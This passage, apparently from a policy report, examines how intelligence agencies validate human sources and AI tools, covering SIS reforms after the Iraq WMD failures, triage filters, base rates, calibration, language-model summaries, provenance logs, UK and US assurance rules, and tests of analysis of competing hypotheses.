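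One well-known report shows how long a sub-source could go unchecked. In September 2002 the JIC said that Iraqi units could have chemical and biological munitions ready to fire within 20 to 45 minutes. According to the Iraq Inquiry's chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, SIS first met the sub-source behind this report shortly before June 2004, and the meeting cast doubt on his reliability.

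SIS did have Requirements officers, whose job was to catch such problems by checking reports, while its Production side ran the agents. Two witnesses told Butler that a reorganisation in the mid-1990s had weakened the checkers. SIS combined both groups in teams whose leaders had to produce results. It also moved experienced officers into operations, which left less senior officers to challenge their own team's reports.

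The Chief of SIS, Sir Richard Dearlove, defended the reorganisation as a way of making team leaders answer for accuracy as well as operations. He said SIS had introduced a tougher evaluation process between 1999 and 2001 but had lacked the resources to apply it to every case at once. Butler partly agreed. He thought the procedures worked when SIS applied them properly, as its reporting on some other countries suggested.

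Davies thinks the trouble began much earlier. Requirements once had its own director on the SIS board, with the same standing as the director of Production. In 1979 SIS merged the two directorates. After the Cold War it lost a quarter of its staff and budget and put the checkers directly under the regional heads of operations. Davies says this seemed harmless because people were thinking about how computers would help distribute intelligence and completely overlooked quality control. An agency that automates collection today could make the same mistake if it treats a triage program only as a faster way to deliver calls.

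### What SIS changed

The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2004–2005* (2005) gives the fullest public account of the reform. SIS found that its formal procedures were adequate but that officers had not applied them everywhere or recorded them systematically. It appointed a senior officer responsible for the accuracy of its reports. This officer reported to two board members, only one of whom ran operations. Each operational area also got a Head of Reporting to manage the officers who wrote the reports, so those officers no longer worked for the leader of the team that ran the agents.

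The UK government added that source descriptions would use the same terms across different types of intelligence. SIS and the defence analysts also agreed a procedure for showing sensitive reports to more experts when necessary, and other agencies later joined it.

Davies argued that SIS had only restored Requirements to the position it held in 1993, and that Requirements needed its own seat on the board. He was relying on a press briefing about a revived deputy director's post, and the Committee's account describes a stronger arrangement. But the Heads of Reporting still answered partly to the heads of their operational areas, who also wanted output. A better test of the reform would be how many agents the new officers downgraded before events exposed them as unreliable. The Committee's report came out only months after the change, too early to include that figure.

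The Committee also found that ministers learned too late that intelligence had been withdrawn, a problem that no new post would solve. SIS withdrew the reports from the source "on trial" in July 2003. The Foreign Secretary learned of this in September, and only because he had to authorise the Committee's access to the material. The Prime Minister found out a year after the withdrawal, when Butler published his report. The Committee recommended that agencies tell ministers at once when they withdraw or amend a report on which they have briefed them. The same rule would make sense for errors made by automated tools. If engineers discover that a translation program has been turning "water" into "fuel", the agency needs provenance records that let it find every assessment that relied on the mistranslation.

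### Validating open sources when machines can fake them

Butler's view that imagery rarely needs validation is harder to defend now that anyone can generate a convincing photograph. Suppose an online video shows a soldier beside a fuel truck saying that his unit will take the port on Thursday. Although the video looks like imagery, an analyst should treat it more like a report from an unvetted agent.

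The questions used to check human sources also work quite well for video. The validator can ask who posted the video first, whether that account has existed for longer than a week, whether the person could have been at the roadside that day, and who gains if London believes the video. The validator should also compare the video with evidence its maker could not easily control, such as a satellite photograph from the same afternoon, to see whether the same trucks and flooded field appear.

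Generative AI may weaken checks on a document's appearance more than checks on its origin and facts. In early 2003, governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents that appeared to record a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. According to Butler's review, the agency compared their form, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded that they were forgeries. Today a forger could probably use an image model to copy a letterhead and a signature well enough to weaken part of that comparison. The forger would find it harder to give a credible account of who first held the document and how they got it, or to make its facts fit records the forger has never seen.

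The number of sources supporting a claim is also weaker evidence than it used to be. Butler warned that apparently independent sources can have a common origin, as when the Allies used several channels to mislead the German High Command before D-Day. One person with a language model can now write 400 different eyewitness posts about the convoy. A validator should count independent origins, and treat the posts as one source until there is evidence that they have more than one origin. Even if the posts fool no one, they can do harm, because they may fill the top of a ranked list and push a true post below the cut-off.

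Detection software may help, but people can rely on it too much, as they can on other automated tools. A video can be fake even if the software gives no warning, and a warning alone should not be enough to dismiss one, because the agency could lose real footage of the convoy. As with agents, the officer who found the video and hopes to report it should not make the final decision on whether it is real.

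### Filters that learn from clicks

A triage program needs some definition of what is relevant, and it can easily get one from analysts' behaviour. If they open a call, the program can count it as useful and rank similar calls higher. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (Stray, 2023) examines what happens when intelligence agencies borrow this method from shopping sites and social media. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, an American government research partnership that helped fund Stray's work, had challenged researchers to generate a daily intelligence summary for each worker, which requires a system to choose reports that nobody has asked for.

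Clicks are a poor measure of value because people click more on whatever is at the top of a list. If the program counts those clicks as approval, an item ranked high by chance can stay there. As other analysts click on it too, one person's preference can spread through a whole community.

In an invented example, half the relevant calls suggest an invasion and half suggest an exercise. Analysts are 1.5 times as likely to open a listed invasion call as a listed exercise call. Each week, the program lists the two kinds in the proportion analysts opened them the week before. Invasion calls make up 50% of the list in the first week, 60% in the second and 88% in the sixth, although the drivers have not changed what they talk about.

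Stray describes a slower feedback loop that may matter more. Analysts who have read mostly about an invasion ask for more collection on fuel depots and less on barracks, so evidence for an exercise may never be collected. He quotes Paul Pillar's account of intelligence before the Iraq war, which compares the work to choosing which rocks in a field to look under. Policymakers kept pointing to the same few rocks, and the volume of reporting that resulted made whatever lay beneath them seem a bigger problem than it was. A ranking program could have the same effect without any political pressure.

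Hughes and colleagues have a similar worry about using AI for triage and summaries. They compare it to searching one haystack repeatedly while ignoring the rest of the field. A test that measures only how well the program searches that haystack would not reveal the problem.

The evidence for these loops is mixed. Experiments with music recommendations found that initially random differences in ranking could grow over time. Many simulations show users narrowing what they consume, but they are typically built on the assumption that people come to prefer what they have already seen. Stray acknowledges that evidence from real platforms is much weaker, and that studies in which people gave up social media found both increases and decreases in polarisation. He does not report a measured case inside an intelligence agency, so the loop there is a plausible risk of unknown size.

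Stray considers several remedies:

- **Diversity controls** make the program include different topics, sources or periods. They rely on measures of how similar two documents are, which may have little to do with whether one contradicts the other.
- **Requests for disconfirming evidence** come closer to good analytic practice. An analyst could ask for calls suggesting that the convoy is on an exercise. But she has to think of asking, and few people adjust the settings on the systems they use, least of all when they have not noticed a bias.
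- **Human ratings** would replace clicks as the main measure of quality. Trained raters would score a sample of the program's output with an instrument such as the IC Rating Scale, which measures whether a report meets the American analytic standards.
- **Predicted ratings** would extend that sample. A second model learns to predict what the raters would say about items they have not seen, and the program uses the prediction in its ranking. YouTube and Facebook do something similar with user surveys.

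Stray considers regular human rating the most promising approach and says that no automated intelligence system is credible without it. But skilled raters are expensive, so their scores will be sparse, and it is unclear who would do the work. He also points out that raters have their own biases, so their feedback could make a program at best as unbiased as a careful analyst.

Raters who score only what the program selected learn little about what it discarded. Having them score whole lists for balance would help, but they would still need to know what the lists left out. An agency could reserve 5% of the places on each list for calls drawn at random from the discards. For the linguist, that would be 15 calls a day. These would displace some useful calls but give the program some feedback that its own ranking had not shaped.

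### Checking what a filter discarded

Even if a reviewer listens to 3,000 calls drawn at random from the month's 990,000 discarded calls and finds nothing relevant, many relevant calls could remain among the rest.

If a share *p* of the discards is relevant, the chance that a random sample of *n* calls contains none of them is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, and for large samples it is close to 3/*n*. Here it is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is 990 of the 990,000 discarded calls. The clean sample is therefore compatible with any number of relevant calls among the discards from zero to about 990.

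Whether 990 is a lot depends on how many relevant calls got through. If analysts found 500 among the 10,000 calls that the program passed, the program could have lost 990 out of 1,490, or about two-thirds of the relevant calls. A manager could therefore mislead ministers badly by telling them, truthfully, that a check of 3,000 discards had found nothing.

A larger sample lowers the bound, but slowly. At ten minutes a call, reviewing 3,000 calls takes 500 hours, or roughly three months of one linguist's time. Reducing the bound to 99 calls would require a sample of 30,000 calls and 5,000 hours of review. If the reviewer finds a single relevant call among the 3,000, the best estimate is that the filter missed 330 in total.

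The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every relevant call she hears. If she catches only 80% of them, the bound rises from 990 to about 1,240. She may well do worse after weeks of listening to calls a program has already marked as worthless. The agency can test her by mixing in calls it knows to be relevant, without telling her which they are.

**Planted test items** can check the filter in the same way. Engineers put 200 calls of known relevance into the incoming stream and count how many the program passes. If it passes 180, it catches about 90% of calls like those, with a 95% interval of roughly 85 to 93%. If the real calls resemble the planted ones, the 500 that got through imply about 56 misses, a much more useful estimate than "no more than 990". But engineers can plant only the kinds of calls they have thought of, so the program may catch every planted call about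 fuel and still miss drivers who call it "milk". The agency also has to label the planted calls in its records and remove them afterwards, or an invented conversation could end up in an assessment.

**Targeted sampling** concentrates the reviewer's checks where misses seem most likely. Suppose 20,000 of the discards are in the new unit's dialect. A random sample of 3,000 discards would include only about 60 of them, so even if none of those 60 were relevant, nearly 1,000 relevant calls in that dialect could remain. If the reviewer uses 1,000 of her 3,000 checks on the dialect and finds no relevant calls, that upper bound falls to about 60. The bound for the other 970,000 discards is then looser, at about 1,455 relevant calls, because only 2,000 checks are left for them. Other good targets are calls that scored just below the cut-off and calls from the weeks after an update. The checks also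 need repeating. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data drifted away from their training data.

**A second filter built differently** can search all 990,000 discards, which no reviewer could. If the first program ranks calls by their translated words, the second might ignore the words and use only who called whom, when and from where. Thirty drivers phoning home within an hour would then stand out, whatever dialect they spoke.

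Suppose linguists find 300 relevant calls among the calls the second program selected, and the first program had already passed 250 of them. The agency gains the other 50 and learns that the first program caught about 83% of the relevant calls the second one found. If it caught the same share of all relevant calls, there were about 600 in total, and both programs missed about 50.

That estimate depends on the two programs failing for different reasons. If both read the same faulty translations, they will tend to miss the same calls, such as the driver's call about going home on Friday. Their lists will then agree closely, and the estimate of what remains will be too low.

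## Analytic tools: testing models and checking their outputs

Once the triage program has ranked the calls, a language model may summarize a week of translations in a single page for the all-source analyst. The cybersecurity chief of the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that the agency's AI tools can speed up work that takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*).

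An agency can test a program more thoroughly than it can test a human agent, because engineers can give the program 1,000 photographs with known answers and count its mistakes. But the result applies only to photographs like those in the test.

### Three ways for a truck count to be wrong

The program that counted 140 fuel trucks may be poor at telling vehicles apart wherever it is used. It may work well in general but poorly on this coast, where haze is common and water tankers look like fuel trucks. Or it may work well on most photographs of the coast but fail on this one because a cloud covered half the trucks. Hughes and colleagues proposed a separate check for each problem. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to the truck count.

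| Question | Check | Who does it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system sound in general? | Accreditation against minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and a record of known bias | A central programme, with PHIA helping to set the requirements | Test it on photographs from many countries |
| Does it suit this problem? | Local technical assurance | The organisation that will use it | Test it on hand-counted photographs of this coast |
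| Is this output right? | Case-by-case checking, using the tool's error rates | The analysts who produce the assessment | Count the trucks in this photograph by eye |

A central team can examine a tool's security and training data once for everyone, but it can't test the tool on every coast. Hughes and colleagues also wanted the central programme to accredit each organisation's own assurance process, which would make it harder for a busy agency to approve a favourite tool after very little testing.

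The West Point cadets relied more on an adviser described as extensively tested, so a certificate should also list what nobody has tested, such as photographs taken in haze.

Some problems don't suit any analytic tool well. Ellison (2026) points out in *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs*, a primer for all-source analysts, that many intelligence questions concern events without precedent, so the data may lack the volume or variety that a program needs. For example, a developer can find thousands of photographs of trucks, but very few cases of a particular army deciding whether to seize a port.

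Ellison also separates AI-facilitated outputs, which analysts could have produced themselves given enough time, from AI-generated outputs, which they could not. The truck count is AI-facilitated, so a specialist can check it by counting. But if a program finds a pattern in millions of phone records and labels 30 phones as belonging to one secret unit, nobody can redo that work by hand. The analyst has to test what else would be true if the label were correct, for example by checking whether the 30 phones move together when the army moves.

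### What Britain has adopted since 2024

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues found that Britain's intelligence agencies had detailed AI policies, but that the government had no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for AI. Since then, Britain seems to have made more progress on local assurance than on central accreditation.

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) gives the best public account of AI assurance in national security, based on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers between August and October 2025. National security organisations mostly do their own assurance. They use standard sets of questions, ethics panels and model cards, which are records of a model's training data, purpose and known limits. GCHQ keeps models and their cards in a system called Bailo, which it has published for others to use.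 Each card goes through a technical review and a separate policy review.

The Ministry of Defence has a policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, and has appointed senior officers to help its different parts apply it. Interviewees described the ministry's AI assurance as "nascent", although they thought parts of defence were excellent at testing technology in general.

Karner and colleagues found no independent body with the authority to inspect and approve AI systems for defence and security, and no scheme to certify the companies that sell assurance. They also warn that buyers may assume every system on sale has already been assured. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (June 2026), from the technology trade body techUK, reports a similar problem in the wider economy, with plenty of demand for assurance but no profession yet able to deliver it credibly. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense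 Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends that the Ministry of Defence help build a market of trusted suppliers and testers.

Agencies have to buy some of their AI. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *AI Assurance for UK National Security*, concluded that agencies lack the skills and money to keep up without industry. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* describes a "system card" on which suppliers would show that their product is lawful, secure and reliable, but acknowledges that suppliers may be reluctant to share everything. A challenger should treat a blank on the card as a reason for more local testing.

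One of Karner and colleagues' interviewees thought that national security organisations generally did assurance well. Figures on how often local testing had led an agency to reject or restrict a tool would be stronger evidence than this insider's opinion.

### Why almost every alert from a "95% accurate" program can be wrong

Suppose GCHQ uses a program to find calls in which someone mentions an order to attack. GCHQ intercepts a million calls near the border in a month, and 100 of them mention such an order. The program detects 95% of those 100 calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

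- It correctly flags 95 of the 100 calls.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 calls, which is 9,999.
- It therefore produces 10,094 alerts, of which 95 are right. That is 0.94%, or fewer than 1 in 100.

A user who reads that the program is "95% accurate" will probably assume that each alert has a 95% chance of being right. But the 95% is the share of calls mentioning an order that the program flags. The user needs the share of flagged calls that mention an order, which also depends on the base rate, meaning how common such calls are. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

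share of alerts that are right = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The same program gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Calls that mention an order | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

Engineers may well test the program on equal numbers of calls with and without an order, because calls with an order are rare and hard to collect. They could then truthfully report that 99% of its alerts in the test were right, even though more than 99% of its alerts on real calls would be wrong.

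Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. The program classifies 989,996 of the million calls correctly, or 99.0%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.99% and find none of the orders.

The program is still useful, because a flagged call has about a 1 in 106 chance of mentioning an order, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a call picked at random. The agency should treat an alert as a reason to listen to the call, never as a finding. But listening to all 10,094 flagged calls at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours, and a linguist who hears about 105 false alarms for every real order may start to dismiss the alerts, including the correct ones.

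Engineers could make the program flag fewer calls, but it would then miss more orders. To make half of the alerts right at the same detection rate, they would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. Until then, "about 1 alert in 100 is right" would be a much better label than "95% accurate". The agency can estimate the share of alerts that are right without knowing the base rate, by having linguists listen to a random sample of alerts.

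### Calibration and drift

A program is calibrated if the scores it attaches to its outputs match how often it is right, so that about 95 of every 100 vehicles with a score of 0.95 really are fuel trucks. In this invented example, imagery specialists have identified the vehicles by eye:

| Average score | Fuel trucks in the developer's test photographs | Fuel trucks in photographs of this coast |
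|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 94% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 41% |
| 0.55 | 54% | 30% |

The developer's results are good enough to support accreditation, but an analyst who trusted the scores on this coast would badly overestimate the number of fuel trucks. A small local test would reveal the problem. If specialists check 50 vehicles with scores of about 0.95 and find that 30 are fuel trucks, the true share is probably between 46% and 72%. Engineers can then adjust the program to show a score of about 0.60 for such vehicles.

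A calibrated program can still be useless. If 36% of the vehicles near the border are fuel trucks, a program that gives every vehicle a score of 0.36 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish fuel trucks from other vehicles.

Drift is a loss of performance as conditions move away from those in the training data. Sometimes the inputs change, as when winter light makes the photographs darker. Software can often detect this by comparing new photographs with old ones. At other times the inputs look the same but their meaning changes, as when the army starts carrying water in its fuel trucks. Comparing photographs won't reveal this, so the agency needs other evidence of what the trucks carry.

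Regular checks on a sample of outputs can detect both kinds of drift if the checkers can reliably find the right answer. Suppose linguists check 50 random translations a week from a program that is normally right 90% of the time, and raise an alarm if they find ten or more errors. They will raise a false alarm about one week in 40. If the program's accuracy falls to 80%, they will notice in just over half of weeks, so the fault could easily last a fortnight before anyone acts. With a larger sample, they would find the fault sooner but have less time for other calls.

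A supplier's update can also suddenly change a program's behaviour. The agency should repeat its local tests on the new version before analysts use it.

### When one model's output feeds another

Suppose the transcription program cannot determine whether a driver said "fuel" or "water". It chooses "fuel" with a score of 0.60 and sends only that word to the translation program. The sentence is easy to translate, so that program gives its translation a score of 0.98. Another program, which turns translations into a list of events, records a fuel delivery with a score of 0.97.

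The analyst sees "fuel delivery, 0.97" but not the uncertainty about the word, because the first program passed on the text without its score. If each score is the chance that a step is right when the steps before it were right, the chance that the whole chain is right is 0.60 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 57%.

Hughes and colleagues warn that errors in chains like this can accumulate or interact in unforeseen ways. Testing each program separately may not reveal the problem. For example, the translation program may do very well on clean transcripts, but the transcripts it receives in practice contain mistakes. A better test starts with the original recording and compares the final list of events with what a linguist hears. Engineers can also make each program pass on its main alternatives, so that the analyst sees "fuel (0.60) or water (0.40)".

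### Language models: claims, caveats and citations

Suppose the translation of call 212 reads, "My cousin heard that the fuel is for the border, maybe for the exercise," and a language model summarises it for the analyst as "Fuel is moving to the border to support an attack (call 212)."

The statement about an attack is unsupported, because the driver never mentioned one. The summary also omits the caveats "my cousin heard" and "maybe", which makes hearsay look like first-hand knowledge. Finally, the citation does not support the claim, although call 212 exists and is about fuel and the border. A manager who checks only that every sentence has a real reference would miss this error.

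Software can easily check whether call 212 exists, but someone usually has to read it to find out whether it supports the sentence. Hughes and colleagues require accurate citations from any language model that analysts use, because analysts cannot verify its output without them.

The checker should read the source for each sentence in the summary to catch unsupported claims. This will not reveal a call that the model left out altogether, so the checker should also take a sample of the calls and look for their important points in the summary.

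Even a low error rate per sentence can make an error likely somewhere in a summary. Suppose reviewers check 200 sentences from recent summaries and find that the cited calls do not support eight of them, an error rate of 4%. If errors occur independently, a 30-sentence summary has about a 70% chance of containing at least one. An analyst who cannot check all 30 should start with those that would change her judgement if they were wrong.

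The agency should measure this rate on its own calls, with the version of the model that its analysts use. Language models change so quickly that an error rate measured in 2024 is a poor guide to a model released in late 2026. A rate for summaries of news articles may also not hold for summaries of phone calls in dialect. Even if the measured rate is very low, the agency should keep some checks, because readers who rarely find a mistake tend to look less carefully. A second AI can help by criticising the first one's summary, although it may miss the same mistakes.

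### What a provenance log must record

Six months later, a reviewer may need to find out how the figure "140 fuel trucks" got into a paper for ministers. With a good provenance log, she can trace it back to the photograph it came from and see who had a chance to correct it.

| What the log records | Entry for the truck count | What the reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The original item, with its time and a digital fingerprint | Satellite photograph 3381, taken at 09:14 | Whether anyone has altered the photograph |
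| The program, its version and its settings | Vehicle counter 4.2, minimum score 0.50 | Whether anyone had tested this version on this coast |
| Instructions and documents given to a language model | The analyst's request and 12 reports | Whether the request encouraged a particular answer |
| The original output, with scores | 140 marked vehicles | Whether someone changed the figure later |
| Each human check | A specialist opened the photograph for four seconds and approved the count | Whether the approval involved any real checking |
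| Each edit, with its author and reason | "Possible fuel trucks" became "fuel trucks" | Who removed the caveat |
| Each later use | Two assessments and a briefing | Which readers need a correction |

The log has to contain the output itself, because the reviewer may be unable to reproduce it. A language model can give different answers to the same request, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version the analyst used. The reviewer can look up a model's purpose and limits in an inventory of models, such as Bailo, but she still needs the log to find out which model produced a particular sentence.

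A log that connects sentences to agents would be very secret, so the agency has to restrict who can read it. But restricting access too tightly is also dangerous. Lord Butler's review showed that defence specialists never saw a significant report on Iraq because of such restrictions. One compromise is to let reviewers see which checks took place and their results, but not the agent's identity.

### American testing rules after June 2026

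In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25) on AI, with a framework for managing its risks. The framework prohibited certain uses of AI and set out concrete steps to protect people's rights, according to a statement by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*.

President Trump replaced these rules on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the national security agencies, but leaves most of the details to later documents with deadlines of 90 or 120 days:

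- By 3 September 2026, the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director had to issue a policy on governing AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established that committee under a chair from the National Security Council staff.
- By 3 October 2026, the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard testing methods to White House officials. The methods may remain partly or wholly classified.
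- Also by 3 October, the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence had to introduce a training curriculum that covers what AI can do and where its limits are.

NSPM-11 does not mention over-reliance or automation bias. Its closest provision is the training on AI's limitations, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that training could not prevent automation bias, which suggests that this will not be enough. The memorandum also calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That should help engineers deal with drift, but it would not stop an analyst from accepting a wrong truck count.

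Commentators disagree about the direction of the new policy. EPIC believes it removes safeguards and gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it as a move towards caution after the administration's earlier hands-off approach. Both could be right, because EPIC is comparing the policy with Biden's rules and Klare is comparing it with Trump's own 2025 policy.

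The intelligence agencies also have a more detailed directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (Directive 505, January 2025). It requires each agency to approve an AI system for the specific use it plans, which is close to the local assurance that Hughes and colleagues proposed. Agencies must also test for unexpected changes in performance, audit their systems periodically, enter every model in a central registry and, as far as practicable, keep data traceable from input to output. They should tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the intelligence, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.

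Directive 505 does not mention automation bias either, but it requires that staff be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings when appropriate. A linguist with a backlog, however, would have time to do this for only a few translations.

It is unclear how much of Directive 505 still applies. Its minimum rules for managing risk came from NSM-25 and the 2024 framework, which are no longer in force. NSPM-11 does not name the directive, so ODNI could treat it as part of the "associated guidance" that the president rescinded, or as one of the policies that agencies must now update. Directive 203's general duty to describe the quality of sources and methods does not depend on NSM-25, so American analysts can still cite it when they question a tool's output.

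## Assessment: how analysts and their reviewers question a draft

When the all-source analyst starts writing, she has the agent's report, a page of summarised calls and a count of 140 fuel trucks. She can't check directly what the general intends, the way a linguist who doubts a translation can replay the recording. She and her reviewers therefore have to ask whether the evidence fits her judgement better than it fits the alternatives.

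### From first draft to sign-off

She agrees the question with the officials who asked it, reads the reporting, and writes two or three pages. The key judgements go at the top, because a minister is most likely to read and remember those few sentences. Her manager reviews the draft. The analyst then coordinates it, which means sending it to specialists in other departments, who may dispute a word or a whole paragraph. A senior official signs the final version, or the JIC approves it.

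| Person | What they normally see | What they may never see |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Reports, tool outputs, her own notes | The original recordings and the discarded calls |
| Line manager | The draft and its references | Explanations she dropped before she started writing |
| Specialists elsewhere | The draft and their own department's reporting | Reports too secret for them, and her notes |
| Senior official or JIC | The agreed text and any recorded dissent | Caveats that disappeared during coordination |
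| Foreign Secretary | The final paper, or a summary of it | Most of the above |

The people with the most authority over the paper therefore know the least about how the analyst wrote it. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, similarly complains that finished documents usually leave out the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed, so a reviewer who wants them has to ask.

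Reviewers have varied a great deal in how hard they question drafts. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analytic directorate in the 1980s, personally reviewed almost all its in-depth assessments and current articles before publication. According to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, he raised the standard from "looks good to me" to "show me your evidence". He rejected many drafts that managers had already approved.

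Gates had a deputy and two assistants to help him, and human analysts could write only a limited number of drafts. A manager who has six hours a week to review six drafts can spend an hour on each. If AI helps her team write 18 drafts a week, she has 20 minutes for each, unless somebody gives her more time or tells the team to write less.

### When a machine writes the first draft

*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, reported that some analytic managers in both countries were still banning generative AI or severely limiting its use. The CIA now plans to put AI "coworkers" in its analytic platforms. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said they would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards" but would not do the analysts' thinking for them, according to Defense One's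 *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

That line may be difficult to hold. Suppose the analyst asks a language model, "How would the army seize the port?" It returns a competent account of routes, units and timings, but omits the yearly exercise because she did not ask about it. She tries a more neutral question, and the answer has four paragraphs on an attack and one on the exercise. She corrects two place names, changes "will" to "is likely to" and sends the draft to her manager. Each of her edits improved the text, but the leading hypothesis and the amount of space given to its rival came from the model's output.

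An analyst who reviews a draft is judging an answer instead of writing one. This can be easier, and an expert may do it very well. But she will mostly consider the arguments in the draft. If it gives three explanations, she has to make a separate effort to notice that a fourth is missing.

A muddled paragraph used to suggest to a manager that the analyst had not thought the problem through, and the manager could send it back for that reason alone. That clue is gone when analysts use language models, which write clearly whether or not the reasoning is sound. The manager may also be unable to tell a draft that the model wrote and the analyst edited from one that the analyst wrote and the model polished. The manager should ask different questions about each. If the model wrote the draft, the manager should ask what the analyst believed before reading the model's answer and which explanations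 the analyst looked for independently. A provenance log would help if the manager has time to read it.

Automated checking against tradecraft standards could worsen this problem by making token compliance with Directive 203 almost effortless. A model could write the paragraph on the exercise in one run and confirm in a second that the draft contains an alternative.

User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether analysts question a draft. *SmartBook* (2023) describes a system that drafts situation reports. Ten intelligence analysts and two decision makers from Canadian government boards tried it. Among the participants, 70% strongly agreed that most analysts would learn it very quickly, and 80% strongly disagreed that it was difficult to use. The researchers also reviewed the quality of the text and had an expert analyst edit it as a first draft. These are sensible tests of a drafting tool,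 but an analyst who finds it easy to use could still adopt its first hypothesis without noticing.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Agencies have long tried to make reasoning easier to inspect by using structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures for working through a problem. In a key assumptions check, for example, the analyst lists her assumptions and asks what would follow if each were false.

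The best-known technique is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps. The analyst lists the possible explanations, lists the evidence, and puts both in a matrix. She removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. She then tries to disprove each explanation, and provisionally prefers the one with the least evidence against it. She checks how much the result depends on a few pieces of evidence, reports how likely each explanation is, and names future events that would change her mind.

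In this short matrix for the port, C means the evidence is consistent with the explanation, and I means it is inconsistent.

| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent says fuel is moving to the border | C | C | C |
| The program counts 140 fuel trucks | C | C | C |
| A driver says the convoy goes home on Friday | I | C | C |
| A field hospital has received fresh blood | C | I | I |
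| State television threatens the port every night | C | I | C |
| Nobody has seen the engineers needed to run a captured port | I | C | C |
| **Items against** | **2** | **2** | **1** |

The matrix shows the least evidence against a bluff, but it is probably more useful for changing how much weight the analyst gives the fuel. The agent's report and the truck count both fit all three explanations, so they give no reason to prefer an attack, even though they may have dominated the first draft.

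It also helps her decide which machine output to check first. The driver's remark comes from a single machine translation of a dialect that the program handles badly. Without that remark, only one item would count against an attack, the same number as against a bluff. So she should ask a linguist to replay that call before asking anyone to recount the trucks.

Counting the items against each explanation is much harder to defend. Suppose the army has massed near this border 20 times, and 17 of these were exercises, two were bluffs and one was an attack. On that record, an exercise was 8.5 times as likely as a bluff before the new evidence arrived. A bluff becomes the more likely explanation only if the new evidence favours it over an exercise by more than 8.5 to one. The item counts of two and one don't show whether it does.

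A language model can now fill in such a matrix in seconds. The result looks rigorous, but each C or I is another machine judgement, and the analyst has to check all 18.

### What controlled tests of the technique found

The most informative test used working analysts. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation to use ACH or no set technique. The organisation's own trainers taught the ACH group the technique in a half-day session. The analysts had been in the job for about 14 months on average.

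Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The instructions gave each tribe's size and 12 pieces of evidence about the man, such as the language he spoke, with the percentage of each tribe that fitted each piece. They also said he had told the truth. The researchers could therefore calculate the right answer. The Conda tribe was the most likely at 46%, although the Dengo, at 31%, were the largest tribe.

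| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion consistent with their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH made analysts more thorough but barely more likely to get the answer right, and neither group did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The difference in correct answers was about three percentage points, but the sample is too small to rule out a real effect, with a 95% interval from roughly 24 points worse to 29 points better.

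The result for the tribes' sizes is less likely to be chance. The sizes are base rates, like the 17 exercises out of 20, and ACH has no step for using base rates. Analysts working through the matrix apparently stopped looking at the sizes, even though they were printed in front of them and half of the untrained group used them.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that ACH did not improve the accuracy of the probabilities that analysts in the same experiment gave to the tribes. A two-step statistical correction worked much better, reducing the average error by 61%. The researchers first adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that the chances of all the possibilities added up to 100%, and then combined the adjusted figures across analysts.

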